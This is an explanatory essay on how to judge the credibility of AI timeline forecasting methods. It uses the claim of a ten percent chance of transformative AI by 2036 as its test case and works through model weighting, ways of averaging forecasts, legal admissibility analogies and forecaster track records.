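# Criteria for counting an AI timeline forecasting method as credible

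## The ten percent claim and the forecasts behind it

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Most forecasters give the probability that this will happen by a certain date, or a median year, by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. Funders, governments and AI companies use these estimates to decide how soon they need to prepare. The estimates differ by decades, partly because forecasters use very different methods. Some poll researchers, some extrapolate the growth of computing power, and some look at how long earlier technologies took to arrive.

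One well-known claim is that the probability of transformative AI by about 2036 is at least ten percent. It has two versions. The universal claim is that every credible method gives at least ten percent. The average claim is that the weighted average of the credible methods is at least ten percent, so a high result from one method can make up for a low result from another. Both versions depend on which methods count as credible. The universal claim is true whatever the evidence if the test for credibility happens to exclude every method that gives less than ten percent, and false if the test admits even one.

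### What counts as transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a change in the world as large as the industrial revolution. The term comes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, where Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, compared the change to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left so much to judgment, he added a longer definition with three routes, any one of which is enough:

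- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human labour.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself.

Karnofsky wanted a wider term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. He argued that AI might transform science while lacking many human abilities. By 2021, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, he was concentrating on PASTA, his name for AI systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

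Small changes in definition can shift forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports a 69-year gap between the answers to two nearly equivalent questions in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast for machines that can outperform human workers at lower cost was 2047 when the question was about every task, and 2116 when it was about every occupation. The review also separates three events that forecasters often treat as one: a system with the ability exists in some laboratory, firms use it widely, and its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Karnofsky's forecasts concern the development of the system, which is easier to reach by 2036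 than a visible change in the world economy. Some definitions are even easier to meet. As the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI already amounts to AGI. For anyone who accepts that argument, a ten percent floor for AGI is no longer a forecast.

### Karnofsky's estimate and the table behind it

The year 2036 comes from the 2016 essay, in which Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within the next twenty years at 10 percent or more. He called this view moderately robust, and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1 percent or more. He based his estimate largely on many private, undocumented conversations, above all with three junior AI researchers who were also his friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Over the next five years the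 organisation produced a series of long technical reports, partly to give critics something definite to argue against.

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky drew on those reports to estimate a chance of more than 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He divided the evidence in a table into probability estimates and what he called angles on the burden of proof, meaning reasons to demand more or less evidence before believing such a forecast.

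| Line of evidence | Karnofsky's heading | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Probability estimates | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | Probability estimates | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Odds that any given century is the most important one | Burden of proof | none | none | none |
| Semi-informative priors | Burden of proof | 8% | 13% | 20% |
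| Economic history and growth models | Burden of proof | none | explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, on one extrapolation | none |
| History of AI hype | Burden of proof | none | none | none |
| Karnofsky's overall estimate | | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Only three lines of evidence carry a probability for 2036, and each comes from a different kind of method.

The survey is a judgment-based forecast, meaning a probability that a person or group gives without using a formal model. AI researchers answered a question about human-level machine intelligence with numbers or dates. Karnofsky takes their answers to imply about a 20 percent chance by 2036, and notes that a minority who read slightly different wording gave much later dates. He also doubts that the respondents had thought hard about the question. He writes that relying on them alone would be like relying on solar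 energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know part of the picture, but forecasting is a different activity from building the technology.

Biological anchors, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy built in 2020, is an inside-view model, meaning it forecasts from the details of AI progress. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could afford that much. The forecast assumes that methods roughly like present ones, given enough computation, can produce a model that does those tasks. Anyone who thinks a new idea is also needed will expect a later date than the model gives.

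The semi-informative priors model takes the outside view, forecasting from base rates in comparable past cases. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats the effort put into AI since 1956 as a run of failed attempts and estimates how likely the next attempts are to succeed. He does not consider how good AI has become. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors*, an explainer of his model, contrasts it on this point with Cotra's, which starts from the inner workings of AI. Davidson's best guess for AGI by the end of 2036 is 8 percent, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1 to 18 percent.

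The three kinds overlap. Davidson set the weights in his model by intuition, and a person who gives a judgment may have read all the existing models. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI*, a 2024 survey of forecasts, counts a number as model-based if an explicit quantitative model outputs it directly. By that test, Karnofsky's own "more than 10 percent" is a judgment.

The remaining rows give no probability for 2036, but they bear on how surprising an early date should be. One rests on the idea that very few centuries can be the most important in history. Karnofsky counts all the centuries humanity has had and might have, and gets prior odds between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for this one. He answers that this century stands out even without considering AI, because the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. That brings him to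 about 1 in 1,000, still about a hundred times below his own estimate. The growth row is more directly relevant to the ten percent floor for 2036. World output has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and transformative AI would mean much faster growth. Karnofsky replies that growth has mostly accelerated over history, and that one extrapolation of the long trend reaches explosive growth, above 30 percent a year, between 2043 and 2065, still after 2036. He concedes that the steady-growth argument makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier.

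### The 8 percent under the second heading

Karnofsky's table therefore contains a figure below ten percent. He did not list it among the probability estimates because Davidson offers it as a prior, a starting point for someone who has not yet looked at the evidence about current AI. Karnofsky uses it the same way. He says 8 percent is lower than his own figure "but not much lower", so the specific evidence about AI does not have an enormous gap to close. On this reading, the 8 percent is what a forecaster believes before consulting the other two estimates, and it does not compete with them.

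That defence holds only if the specific evidence deserves trust. A reader who thinks that researchers' guesses are worthless, and that comparisons with the brain are little better, has no reason to move up from the prior of 8 percent. For such a reader, semi-informative priors is a low-probability method, meaning that its output for 2036 is below ten percent, and the universal claim was already false when Karnofsky published his table. The average claim has better support. With equal weights, and with biological anchors at its lower bound of 10 percent, the three figures average a little under 13 percent, though the average falls to 9 percent without the survey.

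Davidson's 8 percent, however, is for AGI. Karnofsky points out in a footnote that transformative AI could be more likely, since something like PASTA might come without full AGI. Correcting for this could raise the figure above 10 percent, though nobody has worked out how large the correction should be. It would have to be very large to lift the bottom of Davidson's range above 10 percent. In his framework, a result below about 5 percent mostly reflects a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. He considers extreme forms of that belief hard to defend, but he does not rule out the results near 1 percent.

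Karnofsky asserted neither version of the floor. He called his numbers an "overall conclusion" from several angles and gave no formula for combining them. He also wrote that there was "no active, robust expert consensus" behind a statement such as a 10 percent chance by 2036. He claimed only that the estimate contradicted no consensus, because no field of experts studied the question. Outside academics had reviewed most of the reports, some with significant disagreements, and Karnofsky disclosed that many came from the organisation he helped to run.

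### A shorter window and faster progress

At the end of 2026, ten years remain until the end of 2036, down from fifteen in 2021. The shorter window alone lowers the probability that transformative AI arrives by then. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving within fifteen years, with the same small chance each year. After five years with no transformative AI and no other news, that forecaster should give about 7 percent for the remaining ten. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and rises steadily, the figure falls only to about 9 percent. A forecaster who assumes an even yearly chance would have had to give almost 15 percent in 2021 to give 10 percent now.

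Most of the other news points the other way. Rob Wiblin reviews it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast recorded in July. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models complete half the time. That length doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often managed tasks that take a professional 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks long enough to measure the models properly. The AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's code.

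Wiblin discounts some of this evidence because METR's tasks are cleanly specified, the people it uses for comparison are new to the code, and AI did poorly when experimenters let it run a shop or a café. He still moved his expected date for AGI about a year closer. He also argues against spreading the remaining probability evenly over the years to 2036, because by about 2030 the AI industry will be taking so large a share of the world's chips that training can no longer grow at its present pace, and progress may slow from then on.

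Other forecasters have moved in the same direction, though not steadily. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, which tracks individual forecasts, shows that all but one of the forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, while everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The AI Futures Model is a current inside-view model that draws on METR's measurements, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its team's dates had moved slightly earlier.

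Years without AGI and progress in AI don't affect all methods equally. Davidson's model has no input for what AI can do. At the end of 2020, the version that counts calendar years gave a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and six more years without AGI lower that to just under 3 percent. The versions that count researchers or computation depend on how fast those inputs keep growing, but they don't use METR's measurements either. An inside-view model or a person's judgment can account for both the years without AGI and AI's new abilities. So the forecasts have probably moved further apart since 2021, when Karnofsky's figures ranged from 8 to 20 percent, which makes the choice of method more important.

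### The floor in 2026

Many forecasters who now publish numbers give probabilities far above ten percent. Forethought published Ord's own distribution in March 2026. He gave transformative AI about a one in five chance within five years and a median of 2038, so his probability for 2036 is between 20 and 50 percent. He sets a high threshold, counting only AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. In a July interview, he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038. Ord argues that when informed people disagree for this long, forecasters should use a broad distribution. A broad distribution with a median anywhere near the 2040s usually puts more than a tenth of its probability before 2036. His example of someone with long timelines is Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of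 remote work is 2045.

Ord's argument is a good one against confident dates in either direction, but it supports the floor only to the extent that he counts disagreement among the right people. A wider group gives later dates for some milestones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, superforecasters, who are selected for high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 2047 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. That median does not settle whether the chance by 2036 is above ten percent.

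Some people reject even a far lower floor. *The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence has at least a 1 percent chance of arriving within five years. A commenter replied that, out of all possible decades, any single one has far less than a 1 percent chance, and that little or no evidence raises the near future above that prior. The commenter takes an outside view, as Davidson does, but spreads the chance over every decade in which superintelligence might conceivably appear, whether or not anyone is trying to build it. Davidson counts from the founding of AI research in 1956, so the coming decade holds a large share of the total effort. Davidson's comparison seems to fit better, since technologies rarely arrive before people work on them, but a low answer does not by itself show that the commenter's comparison is bad.

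Sarma and colleagues describe as credible some forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years, including heads of leading AI laboratories. The commenter would be unlikely to agree. The probability for 2036 can vary widely depending on whether it comes from a laboratory head's expectation, a poll of researchers, a calculation about brain-sized models or a prior that ignores current AI. Which of these methods should count as credible, and why?

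## Admitting a method and giving it weight

"Credible" can mean that a method passes some test, or it can describe how much trust the method deserves. The universal claim needs a test that each method either passes or fails. The average claim also needs degrees of trust, to set each method's weight in the average.

### How much weight the low methods can have

A single method that gives 9 percent refutes the claim that every method gives at least 10 percent, just as one that gives 0.1 percent would, no matter how little anyone trusts it. The claim that the methods average at least 10 percent can still be true even if most of them fall below that figure.

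Suppose the low-probability methods average L percent, the other methods average H percent, and the low ones have a share w of the total weight. The overall average is then wL + (1 − w)H, which is at least ten as long as

w ≤ (H − 10) / (H − L)

With H at 25 percent and L at 5 percent, the low methods can hold up to 75 percent of the weight. This break-even share depends much more on H than on L. It would still be 60 percent if the low methods gave zero, but it would drop to 29 percent if the high methods averaged only 12 percent. So a critic of the claim about the average gains little by finding a method with an even lower answer, and more by showing that the high methods are too high or deserve less trust.

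Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same arithmetic for a single forecast. Their subject is calculations that put a very low probability on a catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Such a calculation gives the probability of the event only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

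P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and the same chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader should then put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

In AI forecasting, the doubt about a method is far larger than one in a thousand. If a forecaster thinks a model that gives a 1 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 60 percent likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 25 percent if the model is unsound, the forecaster's overall estimate should be 10.6 percent. A forecaster can therefore consistently admit the method, think it probably sound, and still put the chance above ten percent. The result depends heavily on the 25 percent, and replacing it with 15 percent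 lowers the total to 6.6 percent. Ord and colleagues concede that the probability of the event if the argument fails is generally the harder one to estimate. They also note that doubt about a method should lower an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one.

### Epoch AI's weights from 2023

Epoch AI put numbers on this kind of trust in a literature review of timelines in 2023. Eight staff members judged how likely it was that each of five models had essentially accurate assumptions and methods, and Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to one. Two of the models were biological anchors and semi-informative priors. The other three were:

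- The insights-based model estimates what fraction of the discoveries needed for AI researchers have already made, and assumes that the rest will come at a steady rate.
- The whole brain emulation model estimates when computing power, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will all be good enough to simulate a human brain.
- The phase transitions model looks at how many times the economy doubled between earlier shifts to a much faster mode of growth, and asks when the next shift is due.

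The table gives each model's output, the average weights, and the weights of the two staff members who differed most. Epoch identifies these staff members only by number.

| Model | By 2050 | Reaches 10% in | Average weight | Respondent 3 | Respondent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2031 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 2044 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
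| Insights-based model | 8% | 2060 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 2047 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 2042 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Weighted average by 2050 | | | about 29% | about 41% | about 16% |

Two colleagues who had read the same five models would have given 41 and 16 percent for 2050 if they had relied on the models alone. All eight gave most of their weight to biological anchors and semi-informative priors together, and they differed mainly in how strongly they preferred the inside view to the outside view.

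The averages in the bottom row are weighted sums of the printed figures, and they differ slightly from Epoch's published averages. Epoch fitted a smooth curve to the few known points of each forecast and averaged the curves, which gives 27 percent for 2050, compared with 29 percent for the weighted sum. The curves cause some oddities. The phase transitions model reaches 10 percent in 2042 but is at 8 percent in 2050. The published average for 2030 is 8 percent, although none of the five printed figures exceeds 8 percent and their weighted sum is about 6. The definitions also differ, since one model forecasts when a brain will be simulated and others forecast when AGI will arrive.

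Of the five models, only biological anchors reaches ten percent by 2036, so the universal claim is false for this set. Yet Epoch's weighted average reaches ten percent in 2032, even with half of its weight on the other four.

That result might not hold for every member of the staff. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a 2022 critique of the estimate behind the ten percent claim, Cotra's best guess from biological anchors was 18 percent by 2036. Respondent 5 gave the other four models 86 percent of the weight. Even if all four gave 8 percent, which is Davidson's figure, Respondent 5's average would be just over 9 percent. The other seven people's averages would stay above ten percent even if those four models averaged only 5 percent. But Cotra also thought anything from 2 to 45 percent could be defensible. At 2 percent, no model would reach ten percent, so no choice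 of weights could bring the average up to ten.

Epoch's weights are now mostly of historical interest. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* revisits the model that Epoch's staff trusted most. It finds that most of the model's disputed assumptions have held up, but that its headline date, around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. If the high methods have moved up since then, the average claim is easier to defend. With H at 50 and L still at 5, the low methods could have 89 percent of the weight and the claim would still be true.

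Forecasters still assign weights by judgment. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, each AI Futures Model author assigns weights to three ways of anchoring the forecast of when AI can automate coding, and the model combines them. These weights cover only variants of one inside-view model, so a method like Davidson's gets no weight.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The result also depends on the type of average. Epoch AI took the weighted arithmetic mean of the models' probabilities. It reasoned that, because each model starts from different assumptions, the total probability is found by multiplying each model's probability by the chance that its assumptions are right, then adding the results. Ord and colleagues use the same formula with two terms.

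The formula is exact only if exactly one of the models is right, and Epoch's five do not fit that condition well. A commenter on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, a forum post about the review, objected that brain emulation is a separate path to transformative AI. If two paths are open, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for either alone. With the printed figures of 47 and 25 percent for 2050, that chance would be 60 percent if the paths were independent, whereas any weighted mean lies between 25 and 47. The reply was that many of the other models, especially the outside-view ones, already include brain emulation implicitly. That is a fair answer, but it means that the models' assumptions overlap. Davidson's model fits the formula worst, because it leaves out the evidence about current AI without assuming that the evidence is wrong.

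For judgment-based forecasts, Epoch used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10 percent is 1 to 9. Combining two forecasts with equal weight means multiplying their odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability. Epoch chose this method because people's forecasts are all-things-considered views. A forecaster who says 40 percent has already allowed for several ways the world might be, so there is no separate set of assumptions to assign a probability to. Another advantage is that the combined forecast is the same whether people average before or after taking a new piece of evidence into account, as long as they all see it and agree on its strength.

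The two means differ most when one forecast is very low. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which defends the ordinary mean, has the example of two experts who put an event at 10 percent and 1 percent. The ordinary mean is 5.5 percent, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2. This changes the break-even share. With the high methods at 25 percent:

| Low methods give | Break-even share, ordinary mean | Break-even share, geometric mean of odds |
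|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 60% |
| 1% | 62.5% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 19% |

Under the ordinary mean, a forecaster who is almost certain that transformative AI will not come by 2036 lowers the average only slightly more than one who gives 5 percent. Under the geometric mean of odds, the same forecaster can pull the average below 10 percent with only a fifth of the weight. That much influence is sensible if the forecaster knows something the others do not, but bad if the forecaster is merely overconfident.

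In Epoch's data, the choice of mean made no difference to the combined figure for the judgment-based forecasts. The five forecasts, from Cotra, Karnofsky, the forecasting team Samotsvety, the forecasting site Metaculus and a 2022 survey of AI researchers, ranged from 40 to 63 percent for 2050, and either kind of mean gives 57. For the model-based forecasts, the geometric mean of odds would have lowered the 2050 figure from about 29 percent to about 24. The way forecasts are combined can also change the conclusion drawn from an average. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* fitted curves to the three forecasts in Karnofsky's table and combined them in two ways. With one type of curve, the two ways gave probabilities of 19 and 8 percent for 2036. With another type, they gave 19 and 18 percent.

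Epoch never combined the models and the judgments into one number. The models' average had a median of 2089, and the judgments' average had a median of 2045. Another commenter on the forum post asked how much weight each group should get. Simply merging them would count some evidence twice, since the people giving judgments could read the models. All five judgments pass ten percent before 2030, so a forecaster in 2023 would have found the universal claim true if they admitted only judgments and false if they admitted only models.

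### Admissibility and weight in court

American courts separate the two meanings of "credible" when they handle expert witnesses. A judge first decides whether the jury may hear the testimony (admissibility), and the jury then decides how much to believe it (weight). *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosopher's study of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, describes two tests of admissibility. The Frye test, which governed from 1923 to 1993, required that the principle behind the testimony be generally accepted in its field. The Supreme Court's Daubert decision of 1993 gave judges four criteria, none of them necessary or sufficient. One is general acceptance, and another is peer review and publication.

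Frye would be hard to apply to AI timelines because it requires general acceptance within a field, and Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that no field of experts studied the question. Daubert's mixture of criteria suits the subject better, but no single criterion is necessary or sufficient, so the judge has to decide how well a method must meet them to be admitted.

Judges have had trouble separating whether to admit expert testimony from how much weight to give it. Capra (2024), the reporter for the committee that drafted the change to the rule on expert testimony, describes it in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*. The rule already required experts to have sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably, but many courts treated failures to do so as matters of weight and left them to the jury. Since December 2023, the rule has stated explicitly that whoever offers the expert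 must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Capra adds that *Daubert* contains language that supports both strict and lenient judges.

Epoch's weights show how much the universal claim depends on the pass mark. If a method needs an average weight of at least 0.30 to count as credible, only biological anchors passes, and its 18 percent for 2036 makes the claim true. Lowering the mark to 0.25 also admits semi-informative priors, whose 8 percent makes the claim false even though nothing about AI has changed. The average of the admitted methods falls only from 18 percent to about 14 percent, and it would still be 11 percent if the remaining three models were admitted and all gave zero.

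The courts' standard of "more likely than not" would be very strict here. Three of Epoch's eight staff members gave biological anchors more than half of their weight, and the other five gave no model more than half. If those five applied the standard, they would have no credible model left, and "every credible method gives at least ten percent" would be true only because no method was left to contradict it. This is only an illustration, since Epoch warned against reading the weights as exact probabilities.

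Courts also exclude testimony for a reason that mostly doesn't apply to forecasters. As Goldman explains, judges assume that any expert the jurors hear is likely to influence them, so keeping out poor evidence protects the verdict. A forecaster who writes down weights can include a doubtful method and give it a weight of 2 percent, much as climate scientists can give some models less weight than others. So a low bar for admission does little harm to an average if the weights are honest. But it makes the universal claim almost impossible to sustain, because someone will always have a method that gives a forecast of 5 percent.

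### Five kinds of evidence for trust

Goldman asks how a novice, who cannot judge the subject directly, can have good reason to trust one expert over another. He lists five possible sources of evidence but does not claim the list is complete. Four correspond to criteria that people propose for AI forecasts.

| Goldman's evidence | Criterion for a forecasting method |
|---|---|
| Arguments the experts give for their views and against their rivals' | Explicit and checkable assumptions; transparent reasoning |
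| Agreement from other experts | Independence from communities that expect short timelines |
| Appraisals of the experts by other experts, including credentials | None |
| The experts' interests and biases | Independence from communities that expect short timelines |
| Past track record | Past track record |

Independence appears twice because a community can mislead an outsider in two ways. Its members may agree only because they follow one another, and Goldman proves that a follower who would agree whether or not the leader is right adds no evidence. They may also gain from reaching a particular conclusion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to study more promising drugs, so the difference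 doesn't show that their studies were wrong, but it gives a reader who knows only the sponsor reason to be careful. A bias shared by a whole research community is harder for outsiders to detect, because the experts they might ask for a second opinion share it too.

Arguments correspond to two criteria because a forecaster can state all of their assumptions without giving reasons to accept them. Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can assess from those that a novice can check, and explicit assumptions help most when a novice can check some of them.

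None of the four criteria covers appraisal by other experts, although it is common in AI forecasting. Outside academics reviewed most of the reports behind Karnofsky's estimate, and Epoch's weights are also appraisals. Goldman argues that ratings and credentials ultimately rest on agreement with the people who award them. The weights Epoch's staff gave to judgment-based forecasts fit that view. Samotsvety got 0.40 and Metaculus 0.23, while the survey of 738 AI researchers got 0.08. Epoch explained the two high weights partly by saying that most of its staff knew and trusted those forecasting groups. It had doubts about the survey's method, and only 17 percent of the researchers invited had replied. These may be good reasons, but they concern track record and method. An appraisal seems worth about as much as the reasons behind it, which is a fair reason to leave appraisal off a list of basic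 criteria.

All five kinds of evidence help a novice decide whom to trust more, but they are less useful for deciding whether anyone is good enough. Goldman's definition requires an expert to know more than most people and also to pass some absolute threshold of knowledge, since being slightly less wrong than everyone else is not enough. He admits that the threshold is very vague. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five groups of experts and concludes that none of them seems especially reliable. A demanding absolute standard might therefore leave no forecasts to average. It makes more sense to admit any method that provides some information about the date and weight it by the four criteria.

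Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because a novice can often check a prediction after the event without understanding how the expert made it. He adds that novices only occasionally have access to such a record.

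## Past track record

Goldman uses the example of a predicted eclipse to explain how a novice can check an expert. The eclipse is due over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Today most people can only take an astronomer's word for it, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it happens. Once an astronomer has got many such predictions right, a layperson has good reason to trust the next one.

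A forecast of transformative AI by 2036 will be easy to check only once transformative AI arrives or 2036 ends. Until then, the forecaster's record consists of answers to other questions, such as how well AI would do on a test or how much money an AI company would earn, whereas an astronomer predicting an eclipse has a record of predicting eclipses. Nobody knows how closely success on the smaller AI questions correlates with success on the large one. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

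A track record can belong to a person, a method or a whole field, and a good record for one is not automatically evidence for the others. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Ajeya Cotra came third among 421 people who had forecast a year of AI developments. That is good evidence about her judgment but weak evidence about her biological anchors model, whose headline date no longer seems plausible. Davidson's model has almost no record, because it predicts only when AGI will arrive and can be tested until then only by the passing of years without AGI. There is some reason to prefer methods to people. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from the case studies in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that models do better than expert judgment and that experts are generally overconfident.

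### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on ten days, it should rain on about eight of them. Calibration alone is a weak test, because a forecaster can pass it by stating the long-run average every time. Scoring rules also reward distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, with the minus sign removed. Forecasters average either score over many questions, and a lower number is better on both.

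Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. One forecaster says 50 percent every day. Another says 80 percent on five of the days, and it rains on four of them, and says 20 percent on the other five, when it rains once. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores differ:

| Forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% on five days, 20% on five days | 0.16 | 0.50 |

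The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules treat confident mistakes differently. A forecaster who assigns a 1 percent probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a logarithmic score of 4.6. If the forecast was 0.01 percent, the Brier score hardly changes, because it cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score doubles to 9.2, and it becomes infinite if the forecast was zero.

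Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average of 0.146 for Metaculus users on AI questions in a tournament held in 2018 and 2019. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5 on a general set of questions, as of October 2025. The Metaculus users may have been worse forecasters or had harder questions. If every event in a set has a 2 percent chance of happening, a forecaster can score about 0.02 by answering 2 percent every time.

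### The 2022 tournament three years later

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast 172 questions about threats to humanity, some about the next few years and some about the whole century, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute describes the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

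Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The benchmarks are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts).

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
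|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four events were far from independent, since the same improvement in language models was behind all of them. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. If they count as a single surprise, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The true strength of the evidence is probably between the two, and much nearer the lower figure.

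The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore owe as much to a general expectation of fast change as to knowledge of the subject.

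The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' accuracy on the resolved questions correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so accuracy so far gives no reason to side with either the optimists or the pessimists about the century. Those estimates concern catastrophes, and the result might differ for the date of transformative AI, which the tournament also asked about. But it rules out the easiest way of using a short record, which is to pick the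 most accurate people and adopt their long-range views.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, and the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1 if he hasn't.

### Predicting no change

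Individual participants in the tournament, including superforecasters, did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

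In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster with the Samotsvety team, warns that predicting no change produces a good track record until a change comes. His example is a world with a 2 percent chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe each year. Until one happens, which may take decades, a forecaster who says 2 percent will have a slightly worse record than one who says zero, even though 2 percent is correct.

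The two forecasters' Brier scores differ only slightly. After 49 years without a pandemic, the forecaster who said zero leads by 0.02 points. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, that forecaster loses 0.04 points relative to the other and falls behind. Under the logarithmic score, the zero forecast would then incur an infinite penalty. But anyone who chose between them by record alone during the first 49 years would have chosen the wrong one.

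Forecasts of transformative AI have the same imbalance in a milder form. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2036 and another gives 20 percent. If it does not arrive by then, the first gave 95 percent to what happened and the second gave 80 percent, so the evidence favours the lower forecast by 0.95 / 0.80, or 1.19 to 1. If it does arrive, the evidence favours the higher forecast by 0.20 / 0.05, or 4 to 1.

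Someone who trusted the two forecasters equally beforehand should be 54 percent confident after non-arrival that the lower forecaster had the better view, or 80 percent confident after arrival that the higher one did. So even at the end of 2036, we may not know much more about whether the ten percent floor was right. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 for the lower forecaster would take eighteen independent questions with the same pair of forecasts, all ending in non-arrival.

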